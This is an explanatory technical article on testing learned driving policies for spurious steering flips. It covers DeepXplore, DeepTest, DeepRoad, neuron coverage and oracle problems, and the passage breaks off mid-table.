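# Spurious decision flips in learned driving policies: test methods, documented cases and what they show about objectives

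## Driving policies and irrelevant changes

A driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor input into steering, speed or a planned path. A spurious flip is a change in the policy's action caused by an input change that has no bearing on driving. In the best-known case, which Pei, Cao and colleagues reported in *DeepXplore* (2017), a neural network steered left on one road image and right on a slightly darker copy. Engineers look for flips because a car that acts on one may leave the road. Flips also help show what the policy has learned to respond to, which may differ from what its designers intended.

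### How a camera-based policy learns to steer

Many driving policies learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded actions of a human driver. The standard example is DAVE-2, which Nvidia engineers in New Jersey built in 2015 and 2016 and later renamed PilotNet. Its design goes back to ALVINN, a 1989 Carnegie Mellon project, and to DAVE, a small radio-controlled car that learned to steer around obstacles in the early 2000s.

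*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team collected training data for DAVE-2. Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a person drove, and a recorder read the steering from the car's internal data network at the same time. The team stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r is zero there and passes smoothly from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive). By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving, by day and by night, in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, some of it with a low sun glaring off the road.

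Each training example pairs one image with one steering command. The network, which has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights, computes a command from the pixels. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the computed commands and those in the examples. DAVE-2 is an end-to-end policy because a single network turns pixels into steering commands. The training objective has no term for lanes, kerbs or brightness, so the network may use anything in the image that helps to predict what the driver did.

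The steering network in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) relied mostly on relevant parts of the image. The researchers marked the regions that contributed most to the output, including lane markings, road edges and other cars. Shifting only those regions sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but the plotted values are medians over 200 images, which would not show a rare, large reaction to the background.

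A known weakness of imitation is that a competent driver stays in the lane and so seldom shows how to get back into it. The team therefore added images of the road as seen from a car that was off-centre or at an angle. They took some from the two side cameras and made others by warping frames, and they paired the images with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that before the rotated images were added, a test robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it.

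Later versions of PilotNet output a planned path instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller follows the path. The same steering angle produces different curves depending on the vehicle, the road surface and its slope, and a single angle doesn't indicate where the car will go next. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies built on models that have learned from images and text, can also output paths. Any definition of a flip therefore has to cover both steering angles and paths.

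### When a change of action counts as a flip

Let p be a policy, x an input image, and T a transformation that leaves the right action as it was. Let d measure the distance between two actions, and let ε be a tolerance. The policy shows a spurious flip on x under T if

d(p(x), p(T(x))) > ε.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a stricter requirement in machine learning theory. If a variable Z should not influence predictions, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z. This tolerance of zero is too strict for driving tests, since a car can follow the same bend safely at slightly different steering angles.

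"Flip" here means a change in steering angle larger than the tolerance, whether or not the direction reverses. Suppose a policy steers 3° to the left on the original image and 4° to the right on the darker one. This 7° change is a flip with a tolerance of 5° but not with a tolerance of 10°, even though the car would now turn the other way. A change from 12° left to 20° left is also a flip at the 5° tolerance, although the car still turns left.

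The choice of tolerance can decide a study's outcome. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a generative network to turn fine-weather frames into rainy ones and counted the frames on which the steering angle changed by more than the tolerance, ε. They tested three models from a public contest run by Udacity, an online-education company.

| Model | Flips at ε = 10° | at 20° | at 30° | at 40° |
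|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

At 10° Chauffeur and Rwightman look about equally fragile, but at 40° Chauffeur still has 71 flips and Rwightman has none. Autumn's row is odd because a change of more than 40° would cover most of the range from full left to full right. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the test tool DeepTest, give the maximum steering angle in Udacity's contest data as 25° to either side. Either Autumn breaks down altogether on these artificial images or the two papers measure the angle differently, for instance at the road wheels in one and at the steering wheel in the other.

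For policies that output a path, d is a distance in metres. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses two such distances: the average gap between matching points of the two paths (average displacement error, ADE) and the gap between their end points (final displacement error, FDE). Researchers normally use both to compare a plan with an expert's path, but this study uses them to compare two plans from the same model. It generates both plans from the same random seed, because otherwise a policy that samples its output might appear to flip even when the image had not changed.

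### Irrelevant, partly relevant and information-destroying changes

The definition requires that T leave the right action unchanged, and no formula can check whether it does. Veitch and colleagues likewise say that, in general, the analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious for the particular use.

Slightly darkening an image is a clear example of an irrelevant change. If a tester subtracts 10 from every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, the lane markings stand out from the asphalt as clearly as before, and the image still shows everything a driver needs. Irrelevant changes also occur without a tester. In its 2020 account, Nvidia's team describes preparing a car for a public demonstration at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, on a closed course during a rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. When new fencing and banners went up around the course,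 it failed to stay in its lanes. Retraining with different lighting and different objects at the track's edge fixed both problems. Banners beside a track are almost irrelevant to driving, but this was not a controlled experiment, and more than the brightness changes when rain gives way to sun.

Night and rain are partly relevant changes, because the road bends the same way but a careful driver slows down. How much this matters depends on what the policy outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured only steering, and they reasonably assumed that the angle should stay about the same in rain. A plan that gives the car's positions over the next few seconds also depends on speed. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 37.5 metres in 2.5 seconds, and at 13.5 metres per second it covers 33.75, so slowing by a tenth moves the end point of the plan by almost four metres.

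Two recent studies treat edits that simulate night or rain as changes that should not matter. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) darkens frames, tints them blue and adds noise, and classes the result as a large edit that should not change the correct plan. *SparseWAM* (2026) counts night and rain among its "background edits". Its rain instruction specifies heavy rain and a wet road surface, and it is applied to frames in which another vehicle is 5 to 30 metres ahead in the same lane. A prudent driver would drop back in those conditions. The edits are still useful for comparison with others that add or remove a road user, as both studies do, but a plan that changes under the night or rain edits is not by itself an error.

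When glare hides the road, a policy may change its output simply because it can no longer detect the lane, and the right action may be to slow down or hand over to a human. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the old DAVE robot seemed to drive systematically towards the sun whenever the sun was low on the horizon. Missing information could explain erratic steering, but a steady pull towards the sun suggests that the network used the bright patch as a cue, perhaps for open ground. A second test would be needed to tell how much each factor contributed, and the same uncertainty applies to crashes in glare on public roads.

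Only an irrelevant change gives a clear test, because the right action stays the same and any large difference between the two outputs means that the policy was wrong at least once. If the change alters the right action, or makes it impossible to work out from the image, the same difference may be good driving. Whether a change is irrelevant also depends on its size. Subtracting 200 from every pixel instead of 10, for example, turns most of the road black.

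### The oracle problem

A test needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong. For a recorded frame, the driver's own steering can serve as the oracle. An altered frame has no such record because nobody drove through the altered scene. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still calls this a major bottleneck in validating driving systems. Testers usually rely on other networks, a metamorphic relation or a human label instead.

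In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues tested three driving networks by comparing their outputs. This method, called differential testing, gives several systems the same input and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one of them has erred. The search starts from an image on which all the networks agree, so if they later disagree, at least one has changed its answer. The method needs no labels, but it does need several comparable networks, and it misses any mistake that all of them make. Shared mistakes are a real possibility when networks have the same design and training set, as these three largely did.

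A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. It works with a single network. For example, the steering angle should be the same in fog as in clear air. The rule can also require the output to change. For the sine function, sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), and a tester could require a driving policy to go slower in rain. *AutoMT* (2025) generates such relations automatically, and three specialists judged whether they agreed with traffic rules. A metamorphic relation cannot catch a policy that is wrong in the same way on the original and the changed image.

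The human label is the angle that the driver chose on the original frame, carried over to the altered one. Tian and colleagues begin from a metamorphic relation but end up with a rule of this kind. They accept an output θₜ on an altered image if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the human angle, MSE is the model's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number that the tester picks. A small λ raises many false alarms, and a large one lets real errors through. The Chauffeur model had an error of 0.06. If that figure refers to the scale on which the models' outputs run from −1 to 1, with 1 standing for 25°, then λ = 5 allows a deviation of about 14° from the human driver. The rule is also kinder to inaccurate models, whose larger error on ordinary images buys them a wider margin on altered ones.

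These oracles can disagree about the same pair of images. Suppose the human steered straight ahead, while the policy steers 8° left on the original and 1° left on the darker copy. A metamorphic relation with a 5° tolerance counts the 7° difference as a flip. Comparison with the human label correctly passes the darker image, because the alteration happened to improve the steering. Human labels are also imperfect. Nvidia's drivers typically wandered around the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the company eventually trained on lane centres marked by human labellers instead of the path driven. Some alterations also make the original label unusable. Tian and colleagues point out that after a rotation of 30 degrees the correct steering depends on what the rotated image contains, and they left such cases out of their count.

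### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded input, and its actions do not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so each action changes the next image. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes open-loop testing as needing few resources and no simulator, but never exposing the model to the consequences of its own actions. The darker-image case came from an open-loop test. The caption in *DeepXplore* describes the car crashing into the guardrail, but the network only processed recorded frames on a laptop.

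A flip is an open-loop concept because it compares two outputs for the same moment on the road. Once two closed-loop runs diverge, the policy no longer faces the same scene in both, so the tester has to measure something else, such as whether the car left its lane. The effect on the car may be milder than the flip suggested. DAVE-2 processed 30 frames a second, so a wrong command on one frame had little time to act. Nvidia's engineers saw PilotNet's predicted path jump back and forth between frames, but the car still drove reasonably well because its inertia smoothed out the jumps.

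It may also be worse, because a small error that persists carries the car towards positions that the training data hardly covers, as happened with the drifting robot. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors and the ability to recover among what open-loop tests cannot measure. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), this is because open-loop tests score the policy in situations that an expert got into, whereas closed-loop tests score it in situations that it got itself into.

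*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes, with scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. The rank correlation between overall scores was 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings), but only eight methods had complete results on both, and some pairs of methods ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks. Earlier work cited in the paper found no reliable correlation between closed-loop scores and ADE or FDE. These metrics measure distance from an expert's path rather than distance between two plans from the same policy, but the finding is still a reason not to treat metres of displacement as a direct measure of crash risk.

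Closed-loop tests can also mislead. Nvidia's simulator warped frames of real video to show the view from the simulated car's position. The warping assumed flat ground, so it distorted poles and other upright objects in ways that revealed where the human driver had been. In mid-2019, simulator scores kept rising while driving on the road became less stable. Bojarski and colleagues traced the discrepancy to networks that steered by the distortions. To confirm this, they recorded the same highway twice, with the human driver close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right, and ran the networks in simulation on both recordings. A sound network should take the same path both times. The affected networks shifted towards the human's path, often by more than half of the human's offset. After the team changed the training target to lane centres, the shift fell below 5% of the offset.

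## White-box search: DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues found the darker-image case with DeepXplore, a tool that alters an image until several networks disagree about it. The tool is white-box because it uses the networks' weights and internal activations, while a black-box tool uses only inputs and outputs. DeepXplore combines differential testing with neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a network a set of tests has exercised. It produced disagreements among driving networks from most of its starting images. It is much less clear how often such disagreements would occur on a road, and whether neuron coverage helps to find them.

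### The search, step by step

Each search starts from a seed, an ordinary image that needs no human label. All the networks must give the same answer on the seed. Call that answer c. DeepXplore then picks one network at random, Fⱼ, and changes the image so as to pull Fⱼ away from c while the other networks stay with it. If Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to answer c on image x, the disagreement term is

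obj₁(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c].

The tester chooses λ₁. The larger it is, the more the search favors lowering Fⱼ's confidence in c over keeping the other networks' confidence high. Suppose three networks each give c a probability of 0.9 on the seed. With λ₁ = 1, the term equals 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to the image lowers Fⱼ's probability to 0.3 and the other two only to 0.85, the term rises to 1.4.

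The coverage term rewards waking up a part of the network that earlier tests left idle. DeepXplore picks a neuron n that no test has yet activated and tries to raise its output, fₙ(x), above a threshold t. The full objective is a weighted sum:

obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x).

DeepXplore combines disagreement and coverage in its search objective because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in slightly different images, while a search for coverage alone might find few faults.

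DeepXplore maximises this sum by gradient ascent. It computes the gradient G = ∂obj/∂x, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training a network relies on a similar calculation, but training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas DeepXplore holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It modifies G to satisfy a realism constraint, which gives G′, and takes a step of size s:

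x ← x + s · G′.

The networks then process the new image. If Fⱼ's output now differs from the others', DeepXplore saves the image as a "difference-inducing input", updates its record of activated neurons and moves to the next seed. Otherwise it takes another step. The whole run ends when neuron coverage reaches the tester's target.

These formulas suit networks that classify images. A steering network outputs a single number, the steering angle, so it has no probability of "left" for the search to lower. The paper does not give a steering version of the objective. The obvious substitute is to use the angle, with the search pushing one network's angle to the right and the others' to the left.

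### Keeping the images realistic

An unconstrained search could change every pixel separately, as many adversarial attacks do, and the result might look like nothing a camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only three kinds of change to images:

- **Lighting.** Every pixel value rises or falls by the same amount. DeepXplore averages G over the whole image and brightens the image if the average is positive or darkens it if the average is negative.
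- **One covered patch.** Only the pixels inside a single small rectangle may change, as if something were blocking part of the lens.
- **Dirt.** Several tiny patches may change, and they can only get darker.

Foretellix, a company that sells software for verifying automated vehicles, discussed the choice of constraints with the researchers. According to Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), the researchers chose these constraints because gradients can guide them efficiently. Gradients cannot guide a rotation or a mirror image in the same way, so a tester would have to try such changes at random. The researchers had also tried starting from random pixels instead of real photographs. The networks disagreed about the resulting images, but the images did not look real.

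Foretellix objected that small changes to recorded frames can never produce a new situation, such as traffic driving on the other side of the road. That is a serious gap in a general safety test, but it matters less in a search for spurious flips, where the situation is supposed to stay the same. Of the three constraints, uniform lighting is the closest to being irrelevant to driving, at least when the change is small. All the driving counts below come from runs with only the lighting constraint.

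### What gradients add when only brightness changes

Under the lighting constraint, DeepXplore can only reach images of the form x + b, where b is one number added to every pixel. Each step therefore makes the whole image either brighter or darker. Because the step size is fixed, the gradient determines only the direction of each step.

Using the gradient can save little or no work. Suppose two networks steer left on a seed image, and one of them switches to right once the image is at least 30 grey levels darker. With a step size of 10 and a gradient that points towards darker at every step, DeepXplore needs three steps. A tester without gradients could try shifts of −10, +10, −20, +20 and −30 in turn and would find the disagreement on the fifth try. The gradient saves two tries, but computing it roughly doubles the work of each step, so the total work is no lower.

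The gradient can also point the wrong way. Suppose that slight darkening makes the two networks agree more closely, and that they diverge only with further darkening. At the seed, the gradient then favours brightening. The search moves to, say, +20, where the gradient reverses. It then steps back to +10 and keeps alternating between those two images, so it never reaches the disagreement at −30. The tester who tries each brightness in turn still finds it on the fifth try.

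Testing every brightness is practical here. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a step of 10, there are about 50 shifts to test. For 2,000 seeds and three networks, that makes 300,000 predictions, which would take less than three hours even at the 30 frames a second that DAVE-2 processed in a car. Unlike gradient ascent, the sweep would also find the smallest shift that causes a disagreement on each seed and the share of seeds affected at each level of brightness.

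Gradients are worth computing under the covered-patch constraint. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a colour image contains 300 values. Even if each could take only two settings, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. A gradient gives a useful direction for changing all 300 values at once.

### The driving experiment

Pei and colleagues tested three small steering networks based on Nvidia's DAVE-2. They trained the networks on the same 101,396 images from Udacity's contest, each paired with the human driver's steering angle, and kept 5,614 images for testing. For each run, they drew 2,000 seed images at random from the test set. The settings were λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1, s = 10 and t = 0.

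| Network | Difference from Nvidia's design | Neurons | Reported accuracy | Difference-inducing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | None | 1,560 | 99.91% | 1,720 (86.0%) |
| DAVE-norminit | Lacks the first layer that rescales values; normalised starting weights | 1,560 | 99.94% | 1,866 (93.3%) |
| DAVE-dropout | Fewer layers; random neurons switched off during training | 844 | 99.96% | 1,930 (96.5%) |

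The accuracy column gives one minus the mean squared error between the network's steering angle and the driver's, not the percentage of frames on which the network steered correctly. DAVE-orig's 99.91% corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.0009, whose square root is 0.03. That is about 0.75° if an output of 1 stands for 25°, or 1.7° if the outputs are in radians; the paper does not give the unit. Either would be a good average, but almost any steering network would score highly on this measure. On a road where the driver's angles have a root mean square of 0.1, a network that always steered straight ahead, regardless of the image, would have a mean squared error of 0.01 and an "accuracy" of 99%.

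DeepXplore looks for one brightness at which the networks disagree, so the high share of successful searches means only that such a brightness exists for most seeds. It doesn't measure how often the networks would disagree at a brightness that a car is likely to meet. As printed, the algorithm keeps changing the image until a disagreement appears, and the only limit on the total change is the range of possible pixel values. The paper doesn't report how much darker or brighter the 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images were than their seeds. Some may look almost unchanged, like the published example, while others may have lost the lane markings altogether, which would make the change relevant to the driving decision.

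The researchers measured how long DeepXplore took to find its first driving disagreement at different step sizes, averaging over ten runs. It took 0.51 seconds with a step of 0.01 and 0.54 seconds with a step of 100. A search with the smaller step needs 10,000 steps to change the brightness as much as one step of 100 does, so the times should have been far apart if large changes had been necessary. The times did differ widely for general photographs from the ImageNet collection, where the search took 9.3 seconds with a step of 0.01 and 1.06 seconds with a step of 10. Most likely, the first driving disagreements came within a few steps, on seeds where the networks were already close to disagreeing. The timings cover only the first disagreement in each run, so they don't show how large a change the remaining seeds needed.

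A further experiment shows how easily a guided search can find inputs on which similar networks disagree. The team trained a small digit-reading network on 60,000 images and compared it with variants trained on different versions of that set. DeepXplore needed an average of 616 steps to find a disagreement when the training sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. It failed to find one within 1,000 steps only when the sets differed by a single image. Nearly identical networks can therefore still disagree on some inputs, so the size of a disagreement and the change needed to produce it are more informative than its existence.

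### From angles to left and right

Differential testing can compare digit labels directly, but it needs a tolerance or some other rule for steering angles, which almost never match exactly. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that it is hard to decide in advance how large a steering error counts as a failure, even when the best angle is known.

Pei and colleagues sort the angles into directions, but the paper gives no rule for this. The slides from their talk label outputs in degrees as left or right and include examples in which the output changes between "go straight" and a turn. A common kind of rule appears in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019), a study of attacks on steering networks that also used Udacity data. An output is "right" if it exceeds a positive threshold angle, "left" if it falls below the negative of that angle, and "straight"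 otherwise.

With such a rule, a tiny change can count as a disagreement. Suppose the threshold is 3° and a network's output goes from 2.9° right to 3.1° right when the image gets darker. Its label changes from "straight" to "right", although the car's path would hardly change. A change from 4° to 20° right would not count, because both outputs are labelled "right". A rule could avoid the false alarm by also requiring a minimum gap between the angles. Without knowing which rule DeepXplore used, one can't convert its counts into numbers of flips at a tolerance such as 5°, or compare them with the DeepRoad counts.

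### The guardrail picture

No car hit the guardrail in the darker-image case, because the network only processed a pair of still road photographs. Pei and colleagues inferred the crash from the wrong steering output and the position of the guardrail. They labelled the darker image "Accident" in their talk, and the caption in the 2019 version of their paper still described a crash. The caption doesn't give the two steering angles or the amount of darkening.

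The pair is still good evidence of a spurious flip, because the same network produced both outputs, the road is the same in both images, and slight darkening gives a driver no reason to turn the other way. It is stronger evidence than a disagreement between two networks on one image, where either choice might be reasonable. But it is a single example selected for publication, so it shows that such flips occur without indicating how common they are.

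The error might not have changed how the car drove, since a car's inertia can smooth out a single wrong command. Software can do the same, for instance with a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones. However, *Paper Summary* (2017), a blog post about DeepXplore, suggests that the frames before and after the bad one may also produce wrong outputs, and that a search could look for images that shift the steering gradually enough to pass through the filter. Both are plausible, since lighting rarely changes for only one frame, but the driving experiment tested neither. The researchers also told Foretellix that any real self-driving car would have some sort of wrapper around the network to handle bad decisions, and that the wrapper should be tested too.

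### Which network is wrong

A disagreement does not show which network is wrong. The network that changed its answer may have erred on the altered image, or all the networks may have been wrong on the seed and this one changed to the right answer.

When they need a label, Pei and colleagues take the networks' majority vote, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right than the odd one out. That assumption is weaker for the three driving networks because they share training data and have similar designs. The researchers could instead have compared each network's output with the human driver's steering angle, which Udacity supplies for every seed, but DeepXplore is designed to work without such labels.

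Networks can produce different outputs without any of them being wrong. Foretellix pointed out that at some places a car may turn either way, and that systems that work properly can differ slightly on when it is safe to begin a turn. Someone then has to check the differences by hand. The company also doubted that testers could always obtain several comparable networks, since competing manufacturers have little reason to share theirs.

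A deeper worry is that networks may share mistakes, since images that fool one network may tend to fool others. The researchers replied that in their experiments some errors carried over from one network to another but many did not, and that DeepXplore looks for those that do not. The driving counts therefore leave out any brightness change that made all three networks veer the same way.

A more modest use of disagreement does not require deciding which network is wrong. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) paired a main system with an independently trained second one and sent the cases on which they disagreed to a human. In an image-recognition test, this reduced the error rate, measured as how often the right label was missing from the system's five best guesses, from 8.0% to 2.8%. They also applied the method to a large set of real driving data. For this purpose,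 disagreement only has to identify cases that are more likely than average to be wrong, even if many of them turn out to be harmless.

### Retraining on the inputs found

The paper's abstract mentions an accuracy gain of up to 3% from retraining on DeepXplore's inputs, a result that concerns handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues took three small digit-reading networks trained on 60,000 images, added 100 inputs generated by DeepXplore, labelled them by majority vote and trained for five more passes through the data. They did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial ones. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more with DeepXplore's inputs than with the alternatives.

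The size of the gain is puzzling, because the paper elsewhere gives the three networks accuracies between 98.3% and 99.0% on the standard test images, which leaves none of them room to gain two percentage points. Either the comparison must have started from a lower accuracy, or the other two kinds of retraining made the networks worse. The paper reports no retraining of the driving networks, so it doesn't show whether training on darkened frames would have removed their flips. The labelling method also doesn't transfer directly to driving, since three steering angles seldom produce a majority.

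### Neuron coverage: definition and original evidence

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by its code coverage, the share of lines that at least one test has run. Neuron coverage applies the idea to networks. Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x. Pei and colleagues print the definition as

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for all x in T}| / |N|.

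The words "for all" must be a slip. Suppose a network has four neurons and a tester runs two images. One neuron responds to both images, another only to the first, another only to the second, and the last to neither. The printed formula gives a coverage of 1/4. Each additional test could only lower that figure, which makes no sense for a measure of thoroughness. Elsewhere the paper counts a neuron as covered if its output passes the threshold for at least one input, and that reading gives 3/4. The correct formula is therefore

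NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

DeepXplore first argues for neuron coverage by showing that code coverage is a poor measure of how much of a network a test exercises. A network runs the same few lines of code on every image, so ten random inputs achieved 100% code coverage on every network in the study. When a neuron counted as covered only if its output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75, the same inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% in the three driving networks.

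The researchers then compared pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit each activated about 84 neurons and shared 74 of them, while two images of different digits each activated about as many but shared only 46. Different kinds of input therefore tend to activate different neurons, so a more varied test set should cover more of them.

DeepXplore tested whether the coverage term improved the search by running it on 2,000 digit seeds with and without the term, and repeated the comparison three times.

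| Run | Coverage without / with the term | Inputs found without / with | "Diversity" without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 871 / 776 | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 789 / 680 | 194.6 / 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 734 / 658 | 170.8 / 182.7 |

With the coverage term, coverage rose by just over one percentage point, but the search found 10 to 14% fewer inputs. Pei's team considered this worthwhile because the inputs were more diverse, and they rightly argued that a raw count means little when a tester can produce any number of near-copies of one failure.

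However, the paper's measure of diversity doesn't support the argument. It is the average distance between each generated image and its own seed, calculated by adding up the changes in all the pixels. Images that had all changed in the same way would therefore score higher if they had changed more. Under the lighting constraint, which was used for this experiment according to the paper, the distance is the number of pixels times the change in brightness, except where pixels reach pure black or white. The digit images have 784 pixels, so in the first run the average change in brightness rose from about 0.30 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment thus shows that the coverage term led to larger changes in brightness, but not that the images exposed a wider range of faults.

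In the driving experiment, the coverage term could contribute even less. It could influence only whether the search brightened or darkened an image, and it had a tenth of the weight of the disagreement term.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold and on which neurons are counted. At a threshold of 0.75, ten random frames covered less than 4% of the neurons in each driving network. With the default threshold of 0, and with some hard-to-activate layers left out, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of the same networks in about ten seconds, starting from 12 seed images. A much more thorough test could not score higher. DeepXplore itself criticizes code coverage for the same reason.

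A second criticism is that neuron coverage can miss situations the network never learned to handle. A network that has never learned to drive on the left may have no neurons devoted to it, so a test set could activate every neuron without including a road where traffic keeps left. Foretellix raised this with the researchers, who agreed completely and said that full coverage does not guarantee that all possible bugs have been found. They were considering measures that would also account for paths through the network, meaning sequences of neurons that activate together. Other researchers have since proposed finer criteria, such as dividing each neuron's output range into intervals and requiring a test in each, rather than checking only whether the output passes a threshold. With these criteria, 100% coverage is no longer too easy to reach, but they still measure only what the network contains.

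Evidence from driving networks is mixed. Tian and colleagues, who built DeepTest around neuron coverage, correlated coverage with the steering angle in three Udacity models and obtained −0.10, −0.11 and 0.78. Coverage tracked the output closely in one model and hardly at all in the other two. Even the 0.78 gives limited support for using coverage to guide testing, because a sharp bend may activate more neurons than a straight road does while the network steers correctly on both. Stronger support would require a correlation with errors rather than with angles.

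Harel-Canada and colleagues published a prominent critique of neuron coverage in 2020. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) note that several recent studies had questioned coverage criteria, and they propose instead choosing tests by how much the inputs differ from one another. Like DeepXplore's coverage term, this approach aims for varied tests, but it measures variety in the images directly. It also needs no access to the network's internals, so testers can use it on a commercial system whose weights are secret.

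Defenders of neuron coverage can fairly say that nobody offered it as proof of safety, and that it was an early attempt to solve a problem that had no established measure. Pei and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's Brain team had extended the metric in an open-source testing tool, but its popularity doesn't show that coverage finds faults. A fair test would compare equally large image sets with different coverage and count the distinct faults each exposes. The sets should be the same size because larger ones tend to have both higher coverage and more failures, whether or not coverage helps find faults.

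Neuron coverage is likely to help little in finding spurious flips, because it records only whether a neuron's output has passed a threshold, while a steering angle depends on how strongly the neurons respond. A slightly darker image can weaken some responses and strengthen others until the steering changes direction, without activating any neuron that earlier tests had missed, so adding that image to the test set would not increase coverage.

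## Transformed images: DeepTest and its successors

DeepTest looks for faults in a single steering network by altering road photographs in known ways, such as adding fog, and checking the network's steering against the human driver's. Later tools also altered images but used neural networks to draw the weather. The recurring difficulty is making sure the altered picture still shows the same road.

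### How DeepTest alters an image

Tian and colleagues' DeepTest applies nine transformations to images. It brightens an image by adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, and raises its contrast by multiplying every value by between 1.2 and 3.0. It blurs the image with four kinds of filter, shifts it by 10 to 100 pixels across and down, enlarges it 1.5 to 6 times, slants it sideways (shearing) and rotates it by 3 to 30 degrees. It adds fog and rain with Adobe Photoshop effects.

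The brightness settings only make images lighter, so this experiment could not have found the darker-image case. Some contrast settings destroy information. If the software caps pixel values at 255, as image software normally does, multiplying by 3 turns everything at or above 85 white. A lane marking with a value of 200 on asphalt with a value of 100 would disappear.

Geometric changes to an image can change the correct action. Shifting the image sideways makes the car appear off-centre in its lane, and Nvidia's engineers trained DAVE-2 to steer back towards the centre when shown such images. DeepTest may report a network as faulty for making this correction, even though the network is driving well.

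DeepTest can also combine transformations through a greedy search. The search applies two transformations with random settings to an image and checks whether the result raises neuron coverage. If it does, the search keeps the new image for further alteration and prioritizes those two transformations in later attempts. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image. An image can therefore accumulate changes, and the search does not check whether the road still bends the same way.

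### The tolerance in degrees

The tolerance in DeepTest's metamorphic relation depends on λ, which the tester picks, and on the network's mean squared error (MSE) on the original images. If an output of 1 stands for 25°, the largest accepted deviation from the driver's angle is

25° × √(λ · MSE).

For the Chauffeur model, with an MSE of 0.06, this allows a deviation of 6.1° at λ = 1 and 13.7° at λ = 5. The study's other two models, Rambo and Epoch, had MSEs of 0.05 and 0.10, so at λ = 5 they may deviate by 12.5° and 17.7°. At λ = 10, Epoch would still pass if it steered straight ahead where the driver had turned by the full 25°.

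These tolerances may be about four times too large. A typical error of 6° is surprisingly high for a model that came third in a steering contest, and Pei and colleagues reported an MSE of only 0.0009 for a network trained on data from the same contest. If the 0.06 is a root mean squared error, Chauffeur's tolerance would be 1.5° at λ = 1 and 3.4° at λ = 5.

### What DeepTest found

Tian and colleagues chose three entries from Udacity's contest. Rambo, which came second, merges three networks and uses the differences between three consecutive frames. Chauffeur, which came third, uses features from the previous 100 frames. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single network. Tian and colleagues trained it themselves because no trained copy was public.

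The number of reported faults depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Single changes | Rain | Fog | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 10.6° | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, faults from single changes such as brightness and blur almost vanish, while fog keeps nearly a third of its faults. The counts at λ = 5 show that most of the fog faults come from one model:

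| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
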